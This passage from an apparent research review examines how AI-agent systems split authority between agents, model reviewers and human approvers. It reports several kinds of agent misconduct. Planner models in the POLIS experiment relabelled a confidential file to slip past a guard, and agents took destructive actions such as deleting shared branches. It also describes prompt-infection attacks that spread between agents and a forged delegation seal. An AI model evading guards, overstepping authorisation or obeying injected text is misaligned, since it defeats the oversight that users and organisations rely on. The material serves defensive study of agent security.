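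The language model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. As the agent works, the model proposes changes based on what the tools return. An SMT solver, a program that can determine whether logical conditions are compatible, compares the old rules with the new ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a change from *P* to *P*′ takes effect automatically only when

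*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

This means the new policy allows only what the old one already allowed. Lowering the payment limit to $4,000 passes this test, but adding a second account needs approval, even if hidden text has led the model to treat the second account as necessary. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's updates may loosen the rules when tool results contain an attacker's text. The solver detects any such loosening, but the approver still has to refuse it.

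On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by having the system approve every expansion automatically, so the results measure how well GPT-4o writes rules, not how much protection the solver adds. The initial rules alone, with no updates, cut the rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. No attack succeeded when a reviewer checked the initial rules and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would recognise a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such a reviewer would have few of them to read.

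Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only what the task requires. For this reason, Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. An inflated invoice from an approved supplier would similarly get through if the payment limit came from the invoice.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) takes the opposite default and lets an action go ahead unless a rule applies to it. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other rules can stop the agent, run a prepared action, or have a language model reconsider the plan. If that model is the agent's own, the separation is lost, because the decision returns to the model that the gate is supposed to check.

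With this default, whoever writes the rules has to foresee each danger. Wang and colleagues wrote rules for 25 known types of risky code and report that these caught over 90% of unsafe runs. The rules flagged all 30 programs with predictable cryptography but only three of 25 with a side-channel weakness. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from examples, they caught 87.26% of risky code. Some of these rules failed because they protected only the files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule for a household robot that banned pouring altogether, even to water a plant. Checking a rule took under three milliseconds in runs that lasted 25 seconds on average, so speed is not an obstacle.

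A gate can also apply every rule correctly and still miss harm that comes from a sequence of permitted actions. An agent might be allowed to read a confidential file and to email a supplier, but not to email the supplier after reading the file. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a gate that tracks what the agent has already done in a session. Besides allowing or denying an action, the gate could, for example, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action's arguments or undo a completed step. Tallam has tested the component that makes these decisions, which takes a few microseconds per action, but has not tested the whole system with live agents under attack.

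## Should the approver be a person or another model, and what should it see?

A separate model is the better approver for the many small requests an AI agent makes as it works, and a person should be asked to approve only a few large decisions. The approving model should see the user's request, the proposed action and facts that ordinary software has checked, but not the agent's arguments for the action. Most of the evidence for this comes from companies that sell agents.

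Jing's gate sends doubtful actions to a person, but that helps only if the person refuses the bad ones. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-documented case because Anthropic has compared people and a model on the same dangerous commands.

### How auto mode reviews a command

In manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026.

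Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's log of incidents. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work in a shared store of code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode handles such a request in four steps:

1. Listing the branches changes nothing, so it needs no review. Edits to files inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect them later.
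2. The delete command goes to the reviewer. Claude Code sends it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, after removing the agent's explanations and everything the tools returned, including the list of branches.
3. The reviewer makes a quick check, answering only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the command, it makes a careful check of the same material, reasoning step by step.
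4. The reviewer blocks this command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user about each action.

Users can also write rules that allow particular commands in advance. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary programs, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the reviewer. In June 2026, about 48% of active users of the command-line version had such a rule.

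### What the reviewer should not see

The reviewer never reads the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving. An agent built to finish its task can easily claim that the user "implicitly approved" a deletion, whether or not that is true.

Removing tool results from the reviewer's input keeps out an attacker's text, since emails, web pages and files all reach the agent as tool results. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address for validation, and the agent obeys. The reviewer sees a command to send passwords to an outside address, which the user never requested, and can block it without recognising the trick. The agent still reads the file, so a separate scanner checks tool results first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an injected instruction.

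The drawback is that the reviewer often cannot tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job called abc123 and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. Anthropic's current product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes a similar problem with deletions. If a command specifies a folder only through a variable set from earlier output, the reviewer cannot check which folder would be deleted, so it blocks the command. CaMeL avoids this problem by using ordinary software to label each value with its source.

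The reviewer also stops enforcing a user's limits if they drop out of the conversation. If a user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to upload code, even where its normal rules would allow them. But Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space, and the message may be lost. Anthropic tells users who need a lasting guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

In Anthropic's tests, a reviewer that also saw the agent's messages and the tool results did worse on a set of real overreaching actions, perhaps because the agent's framing influenced it. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that the user had plainly requested. A reviewer therefore needs the user's messages to know what the user authorised.

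Extra context helps if it comes from a source the agent doesn't control. Claude Code itself checks whether a command could discard unsaved work and whether code is going to a public or private repository, then tells the reviewer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that the company added facts like these after a two-week test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. With the improvements, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

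By the same principle, the approver in an invoice system would see the clerk's own request as well as the drafted payment and the account number on file, but not the agent's summary of the invoice.

### How often the model is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic measured auto mode's errors on three sets of actions: ordinary actions from its employees' work, real overreaching actions that an employee had refused or a later review had flagged, and synthetic data leaks.

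| | Ordinary actions blocked (10,000) | Overreaching actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick check, then careful check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The careful check reduces false denials from 850 to 40, but it more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic's system runs an action as soon as either check allows it, so the careful check cannot block anything the quick check allowed. The same model performs both checks and reads the same material each time. For invoices, it might be better to rely on the quick check, which is stricter, and have a person review what it blocks.

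The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. Employees had refused some of these actions, so the roughly nine that the model missed may include a few that an attentive person stopped.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared version. Similarly, a clerk who writes "sort out Norwood's account" has not authorised a new bank account number. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

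Anthropic concluded that auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but arguably worse for those who read every command carefully. It therefore matters how many people are that careful.

### People and a model on the same commands

Very few do, according to an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a project built for the experiment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

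The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the model stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the model alone stopped 800 and the testers alone stopped six. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A human approver and the model together would have missed 110 commands, compared with 910 for the human alone and 116 for the model alone. Adding the human to the model would therefore have caught only six more commands, and someone would have had to answer every prompt.

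A human approver adds little here mainly because the testers missed so much on their own, not because they shared the model's blind spots. The correlation between the testers' errors and the model's was only about 0.09. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the model missed, instead of six. A more attentive approver who caught half of the model's misses would have cut them to 58.

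The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in their sessions and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they get so many. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have differed from the rest, for instance by approving faster, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop. Even early on, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so frequent breaks would not be enough.

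### How far the experiment applies

Anthropic ran the study and has a commercial interest in the result, because a product that interrupts less is easier to sell. Among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes than other users.

The setting probably made the testers less careful than people are at work. They had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test project could do harm. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more alert. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas auto mode's weakness in March was with actions that the user might have authorised. A person has an advantage in judging those actions because they know what they meant by the request.

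Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of tasks.

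Willison (2026), writing from outside the company, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constant prompts, since people who have to click "OK" every few steps will not do it safely. But he points out that the model still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

For many users, the realistic alternative to a model reviewer is no reviewer. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom had allowed every command that begins with "python".

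Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but only 3% of single permission prompts. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, since a plan offers more to disagree with, but the gap suggests that people read plans. A finance clerk could approve one payment run a day, with a list of suppliers and amounts, while a model and the bank's account list check each payment against what the clerk approved. Individual payments still need checking because the agent may not follow the approved plan.

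Anthropic itself does not recommend replacing people everywhere. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### OpenAI's and Google's reviewers

OpenAI and Google also use a separate model as a reviewer, but they give it different information.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review | Chrome's User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Shell commands, network access and changes outside the project | Requests to leave the sandbox | Each action proposed by the browser's agent |
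| What it sees | User's messages, most tool calls, the project's standing instructions | User's messages, agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results | The user's goal and metadata about the action |
| What it does not see | Agent's explanations, tool results | Agent's hidden reasoning | Unfiltered web content |

Auto-review is the feature behind Codex's Guardian. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which fits the finding that Codex's authority scores are the same whether the reviewer is a person or a model. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. With manual approval, the user would have had to review the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped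 to ask the user in three.

If a reviewer gets too many routine requests, OpenAI advises customers to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them. This advice makes even more sense for human reviewers, who get worse at reviewing as requests accumulate.

Auto-review approves 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox, while Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. Planting dangerous requests is a better test. In synthetic tests by Trębacz and colleagues, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of injected attempts to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. The second figure drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though the researchers often agreed that the actions it let through were not serious. These rates are not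 comparable with Anthropic's 17%, which comes from real actions.

Because Auto-review sees tool results, it can check whether the agent found a job's name in a list. It can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. But an attacker's text may reach the reviewer as well as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it doesn't guarantee security. They also don't rely on it to catch a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions.

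Both products limit how far the user can overrule the reviewer. In Codex, a user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse if the policy forbids exceptions. Auto mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside party. A user who still wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

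Chrome's reviewer, a separate model built with Gemini, sees the least. According to *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), Google modelled it partly on the dual-model pattern and CaMeL. The planning model reads web pages and proposes actions, and the reviewer decides only whether each action serves the user's goal. Parker accepts that the reviewer has less context but argues that its job is also simpler. If it rejects an action, the planner tries again, and after repeated failures the planner can hand control back to the user.

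Google also involves the user in the most consequential steps. The agent asks before it opens a banking or medical site, which ordinary software recognises from a list. It also tries to pause before it completes a purchase, makes a payment or sends a message. This divides the work sensibly between a model and a person, because the person gets few questions and each one matters. But Google has not published how often either the critic or the user catches a bad action, so it is unclear how well this works.

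### A sponsored test of prompt injection

Anthropic also paid a company called Trajectory Labs to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents against prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

| Agent | Attack success rate without a reviewer | With a model reviewer |
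|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The 0% means that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Little of this is due to the reviewer, because the same attacks almost never worked without it. The test also doesn't show that hiding tool results from a reviewer is better than showing them, because the two agents differed greatly even without a reviewer. In Codex, the drop from 19.03% to 5.83% is also partly due to the sandbox, which is off in the version without a reviewer.

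Zero successful attacks in 720 runs is less conclusive than it sounds, because ten runs of one scenario tend to end the same way. The test is closer to 72 independent trials, and zero successes in 72 is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against auto mode. It also used its own browser connection, which left out the safeguards built into each company's browser extension. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared, which could change the results.

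Willison asked for more independent confirmation before believing that Anthropic had solved the problem. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) relayed a report by security researcher Johann Rehberger, who got harmful code past auto mode in about 80% of attempts. In a few runs, the reviewer blocked the agent's own attempt to stop the code. The attack was not a classic prompt injection, so it does not contradict the 0% figure, but it shows that a reviewer can do well on one kind of attack and badly on another.

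### When the law requires two people

The EU's AI Act requires two human approvers for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. The European Commission's *Recital 17* defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. This includes a camera system that picks out faces in a crowd, but not unlocking a phone with one's face, because the phone only confirms a claimed identity.

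Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14* bars users of a remote biometric identification system from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could remove the rule from the settings where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

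The requirement does not take effect until 2 December 2027, the date set by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

The fatigue evidence suggests that requiring two signatures could add little protection if the reviewers face a long queue of mostly correct matches. If each reviewer stopped 13.6% of false matches, the testers' average, and their errors were independent, together they would stop about 25%. At the 5% rate the testers reached after 50 prompts, the two reviewers would stop about 10%. If both relied on the same blurred image, their errors would be correlated and they would stop even fewer.

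These percentages are a reason for concern but don't predict how border officers would perform, because comparing two faces is a different task from reading a command, and a trained officer deciding whether to stop someone may be far more careful than a tester in an artificial project. Article 14 also requires that reviewers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may not help much, since the testers knew they were being evaluated and still approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

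An operator could also keep the queue short and plant known false matches, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands, to measure how many its reviewers catch. It could hide each reviewer's verdict from the other, though the Act's word "separately" arguably already requires this. A model could filter out doubtful matches before anyone sees them, but it could not replace either reviewer, because the Act requires two natural persons.

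## How does divided authority leak back when agents delegate?

An agent can gain authority meant for another role when agents pass each other requests, approvals and documents without the limits that originally applied. The best-tested fixes store the original permission outside the agents and check later actions against it, but they can't help if that permission was too broad.

*AuthorityLens* counts how many principals have to cooperate to bring about an outcome, but an attacker who controls one agent may get the others to cooperate just by asking. An invoice system could therefore require three agents to cooperate on every payment and still pay a fraudster who compromised only one of them.

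### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. As *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) recounts, the compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected folder, which also held the billing file. A user with no access to the billing file could run the compiler and name that file as the destination for its debugging output. The compiler would then overwrite the file, because it checked its own permission and not the user's.

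*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the same failure in a group of agents. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains text requesting a payment. The coordinator passes this request to a finance agent without saying that the user only wanted a summary. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. The bank can confirm which agent is calling, but it cannot tell that the request came from a stranger's email.

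*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a variant in which an agent sets up a new agent with permissions that the first agent lacks, then delegates the forbidden action to it. This works only if a new agent can have more authority than its parent, as some of OpenCode's sub-agents do.

Language models may comply too readily with each other's requests. In tests for *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model carried out a malicious request when it came from another agent. Newer models may comply less often.

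Common software for building agents doesn't prevent the problem by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents. All three limit which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorised. In a test with a mock merchant account, LangChain ran a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker, because the tool was on the agent's list and the account number had the right format. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar conclusion about LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, though they ran only LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two.

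### Approvals that go in a circle

Several agents can approve a payment without any of them checking it. Suppose the proposer drafts a payment to Norwood's supposed new account and writes the account number in the team's shared notes. The approver asks a checking agent whether the number is right. The checking agent finds it in the notes and confirms it, and the approver accepts the confirmation. The log shows three agents agreeing, but the only evidence is what the proposer wrote, so the proposer has in effect approved its own request.

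*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists such circular verification among the ways to exploit trust between agents. It also describes approvers that treat another agent's confidence score as independent validation. A compromised agent can exploit this by reporting 95% confidence in a false account number.

To check a proposal independently, the approver needs at least one fact from a source the proposer cannot write to, such as a signed contract. The system could also record what each agent relied on and refuse any approval whose evidence traces back only to the proposer.

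The approval also has to reach the payment agent intact. *Bounded Agents* (2026) limits each approval to a single use for one exact action, much as Jing's gate does. In *L3M*, the model that judges risky calls has no tools, so it cannot act on its own approval. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proves that if any agent in a chain of calls needs human approval for an action, delegating the action cannot remove that requirement. The proof covers only the rule-checking algorithm, so the protection still depends on the evidence of approval being genuine.

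### Restrictions that disappear on the way

A restriction can stop working when agents hand off a task, even if every agent is honest. Suppose a clerk writes, "Prepare Norwood's payment, but don't send it until the delivery note arrives." The coordinator summarises this as "Norwood's payment is ready, delivery note pending", and the payment agent sends the money. The summary mentions the delivery note but no longer makes it a condition. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies this kind of change, and *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls the general problem "constraint drift". The *MasDrift* (2026) benchmark tests whether a user's restrictions survive handoffs when nobody is attacking.

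Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, reports a real case from a company's AI platform. The software was supposed to limit each session to one workspace, but when it failed to set that limit, it silently fell back to a login with wider access. Elsewhere on the platform, an interface reported that it had set the limit when it had not. Neither failure involved an attacker, so even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have prevented them. The engineers fixed the login problem by making the software refuse any request whose limit it could not set.

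### The POLIS experiment

POLIS, a research programme on rules for AI agents, provides the most detailed test of whether restrictions disappear when agents delegate. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) reports 5,280 simulated episodes, including 2,304 in the main experiment on delegation. In that experiment, a planning agent has a confidential file and needs a specialist to work on it. It can use a specialist in its own organisation or a more rewarding one outside, but the file may leave the organisation only with approval or, in some cases, after authorised removal of its sensitive parts.

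In a quarter of the episodes, the planner could relabel or otherwise transform the file so that its visible permission changed to "allowed", even though the original restriction still applied. An invoice system would have the same problem if an agent could rename a confidential supplier contract "general correspondence" and then email it.

The experiment compared six sets of rules, with four models as planners and 384 episodes for each set:

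| Rules | Violations | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Short written rule | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed written rule plus the original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard that checks the current label | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard that checks the original permission | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

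All 22 violations under the label-checking guard occurred in the 96 relabelling episodes. In a typical violation, the planner recognised that the policy blocked the outside route, relabelled the file and sent it. Its instructions did not suggest looking for a loophole, but they mentioned that the guard checks the visible permission. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the violations and a Mistral model the other four, while the Gemini and GPT models committed none. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a more expensive model, also broke the rule in 25% of episodes under the same guard in a smaller test of difficult cases.

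The guard that checked the original permission blocked prohibited attempts in 51 episodes and returned control to the planner, which finished the task safely in 44 of them. The label-checking guard blocked attempts in 32 episodes, but eight of those later ended in a violation. Blocking an action does not reliably prevent a violation if the agent can change the label and try again.

Under the detailed written rule, the planners never attempted a violation in 384 episodes, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. This doesn't show that written rules are better than guards, because the rule included an explanation that relabelling does not lift a restriction, and the label-checking guard's instructions did not. Nobody tried to talk the planners out of following the rule either, as a prompt injection would. The result may also depend on the exact wording, since seven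 violations occurred when the instructions also included the original permission.

The workflow has three roles, but a single model made all the routing decisions in each episode. The specialists never acted, because the simulation marked the task complete once a capable specialist received it. The experiment is therefore evidence about how one planner behaves under different rules, not about several models conspiring.

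### Injection that spreads from agent to agent

An attacker may not need to persuade an honest agent if the injection can take it over too. Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed this in *Prompt Infection* with teams of agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They hid a malicious prompt in an email, PDF or web page, with a task for each agent and an instruction to copy the prompt into its message to the next agent. In one data theft example, the agent that read the document infected a second agent with access to a database, which then infected a third that could write code and send the data out.

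When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the attacks succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents shared the full history. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it reduced the attacks' success by only 5%. Using that label together with a special symbol marking text from other agents stopped every attack in the test.

More recent models seem to resist some forms of spread. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could spread an ideology among six agents working on a coding project. An ideology of AI supremacy infected agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The ideology spread little when the infected agent could message only one other agent, which had to pass it on. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. The paper calls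 the risk "real but currently limited". A false instruction to pay a supplier might spread more easily than an ideology, because it looks like ordinary work.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) distinguishes agents that only store the attacker's goal in memory from agents that can also pass the attack on. A payment agent that stores the goal is dangerous even if it never infects another agent.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, an ICML workshop paper, Paul and Nandy (2026) measured 14 kinds of attack on a team of six agents that analyses financial documents. In their opening example, a compliance agent reads a hidden instruction to approve all requests and sends its approval to the coordinator, which passes it on without checking. The attacker then controls the approval, even though a separate agent still issues it.

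| Where the attack enters | Success with written instructions only | With four added defences |
|---|---|---|
| User's input | 19% | 3.8% |
| Results from tools | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 1.2% |
| Manipulation of the coordinator | 28% | 3.4% |

The defences were signed messages, filters between agents, restricted tools and a monitor for unusual communication. Paul and Nandy report that together they cut the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. However, weighting the last column by the number of attack types in each row gives about 3.2%, so one of the figures is probably wrong.

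Signing messages alone cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. This is surprising because a signature proves only which agent sent a message, and a compromised agent can still sign a harmful one. Signing should work best against messages that pretend to come from someone else. The tests used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the defences could succeed more often.

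### Permissions that can only shrink

One repair for the confused deputy is to judge each request by the authority of everyone who passed it along, not just by that of the agent that finally acts. In Tallam's five-plane architecture, the authority of an agent at the end of a chain is

*C*₀ ∩ *C*₁ ∩ … ∩ *C*ₖ

where *C*₀ is the set of actions the user may take and each later *C* is the set that an agent in the chain may take. The agent can do only what appears in every set. If the user authorised only a summary of the invoices, the intersection contains no payment, so the finance agent has to refuse the request even though it has bank credentials.

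This rule limits each chain but does not add a second party. If a clerk may pay Norwood up to $5,000 and delegates that authority through a coordinator to the payment agent, the agent can make the payment without an approver. The company still has to require an approval that the payment agent's own chain cannot supply. An agent also shouldn't be able to gain new powers by combining unrelated chains. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) makes each request rely on one specific chain, so an agent that may read payroll records for one task and email suppliers for another can't combine those permissions to email out the payroll records.

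In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) tested shrinking permissions on five office workflows. A monitor outside the model records each agent's purpose, the kinds of data and operations it may use, the permitted destinations, and how many further levels of delegation it may create. An agent can pass on no more permissions than it has. With agents running on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the monitor reduced the number of attacked workflows that leaked data from 38 of 45 to nine, and all the legitimate tasks still finished.

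All nine leaks were in code review, which made up nine of the 45 workflows, so the monitor failed in every code-review workflow. The agent's job was to post a comment that outsiders could read, and the attacker had it post the secret as well. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no monitor can prevent this if it ignores the content of messages, because such a monitor cannot distinguish a harmless comment from a leak. Similarly, an agent that may email Norwood could include a competitor's prices in the email. A filter that read the content and blocked every message containing secret text stopped all the leaks, but it let only 20% of legitimate tasks finish.

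In tests of complete workflows, a simple list of permitted destinations allowed leaks no more often than DelegateGuard did. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the task or sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list allowed them. But when the researchers added one unnecessary outside address to the user's original grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

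Permissions can also narrow when data is combined. In *ChainCaps* (2026), a summary of a public price list and a confidential contract may go only where both documents may go. This blocked 59.5% of recorded attacks against GPT-5.1, compared with 16.1% and 10.1% for simplified versions of two earlier defences. But the original documents have to be labelled correctly. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) points out that if someone marks a confidential source as public, later steps generally won't correct the mistake.

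### Signed delegation

Narrowing permissions at each delegation works only if agents cannot alter those permissions as they pass them on. *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested signed delegation on a simulated medical claim that passes from a patient's agent through a hospital's agent to an insurer's. Each agent signs its own requests, and a separate sealed record carries the original authorisation, including the maximum amount. The checks take about five milliseconds.

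The system rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including attempts to change the amount, pose as another agent and reuse an old request. The successful attack took the permissions that the patient's agent had delegated and added permission to approve the reimbursement. The software checked that the right agents appeared in the right order, but not whether their permissions had grown. The test covered one component, and an outsider would still have needed the secret key to use the flaw in a full attack.

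In a separate test, the hospital's agent, which did have the key, changed the maximum from €120 to €9,000 and resealed the record, and the insurer's agent accepted it. This worked because the same key both creates and verifies the seal, so any agent that can check a record can also forge one. In an invoice system, a compromised payment agent with such a key could write its own approvals. The approver should instead sign with a private key that no other agent has, and the others should verify the signature with the matching public key. Donno and colleagues conclude that stronger systems need both proof of who granted the authority and a check that permissions shrink, but they did not test a version with both.

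Dantuluri and Sundi combined shrinking permissions with tokens that work only for the agent that received them. In a simulation with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take 1.5 on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held a copy of its parent's credentials. The 1.5 is the average size of the task the sub-agent was given, so the test confirms that the software enforces the rules it is given but provides little evidence about whether real companies would write narrow rules. A thief who can pose as the rightful holder can still use a stolen token. The researchers' company sells a product based on the same principles.

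### Checks at every handoff

A request can have a valid chain of permissions and still contain a wrong value, so the last agent's call needs its own check. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate compares the account number with a list of verified accounts and the amount with a ceiling before any money moves. To prevent duplicates, it also requires a unique key for each payment. It refuses the call if anything goes wrong.

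ScopeGate stopped the redirected payout that LangChain had allowed and all 48 prepared bypass attempts. It also stopped all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal and could adjust. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main comparison. ScopeGate's own designer ran these small tests, which involved no real payments. An early version let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", because that value did not count as exceeding the ceiling. The list of verified accounts must never come from a model's output, or one injection could change both the payment and the list.

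Filtering the text that agents exchange stops many attacks, but not all. In Paul and Nandy's tests, filters at every handoff reduced the success rate of attacks through tool results from 43% to 9.5%, and wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless messages. Where the next agent needs only a few fixed fields, a program like Alhindi's is safer because it discards everything else.

The checks also have to happen when an agent acts, not just when the task begins. If the clerk cancels Norwood's payment at noon, a payment agent that picks up the job from a queue at 12:05 may still have a permission that looks valid. DelegateGuard handles this by cancelling every permission derived from the one the user withdrew.

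Even a check at every step can miss information that becomes sensitive only when combined. One agent might be allowed to read supplier prices and another delivery volumes, but a report combining the two could reveal a confidential contract. Tallam considers this problem unsolved in general, and suggests recording which sources went into each result and setting rules for which sources agents may combine.

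## Does dividing roles protect against poisoned data, memory and models?

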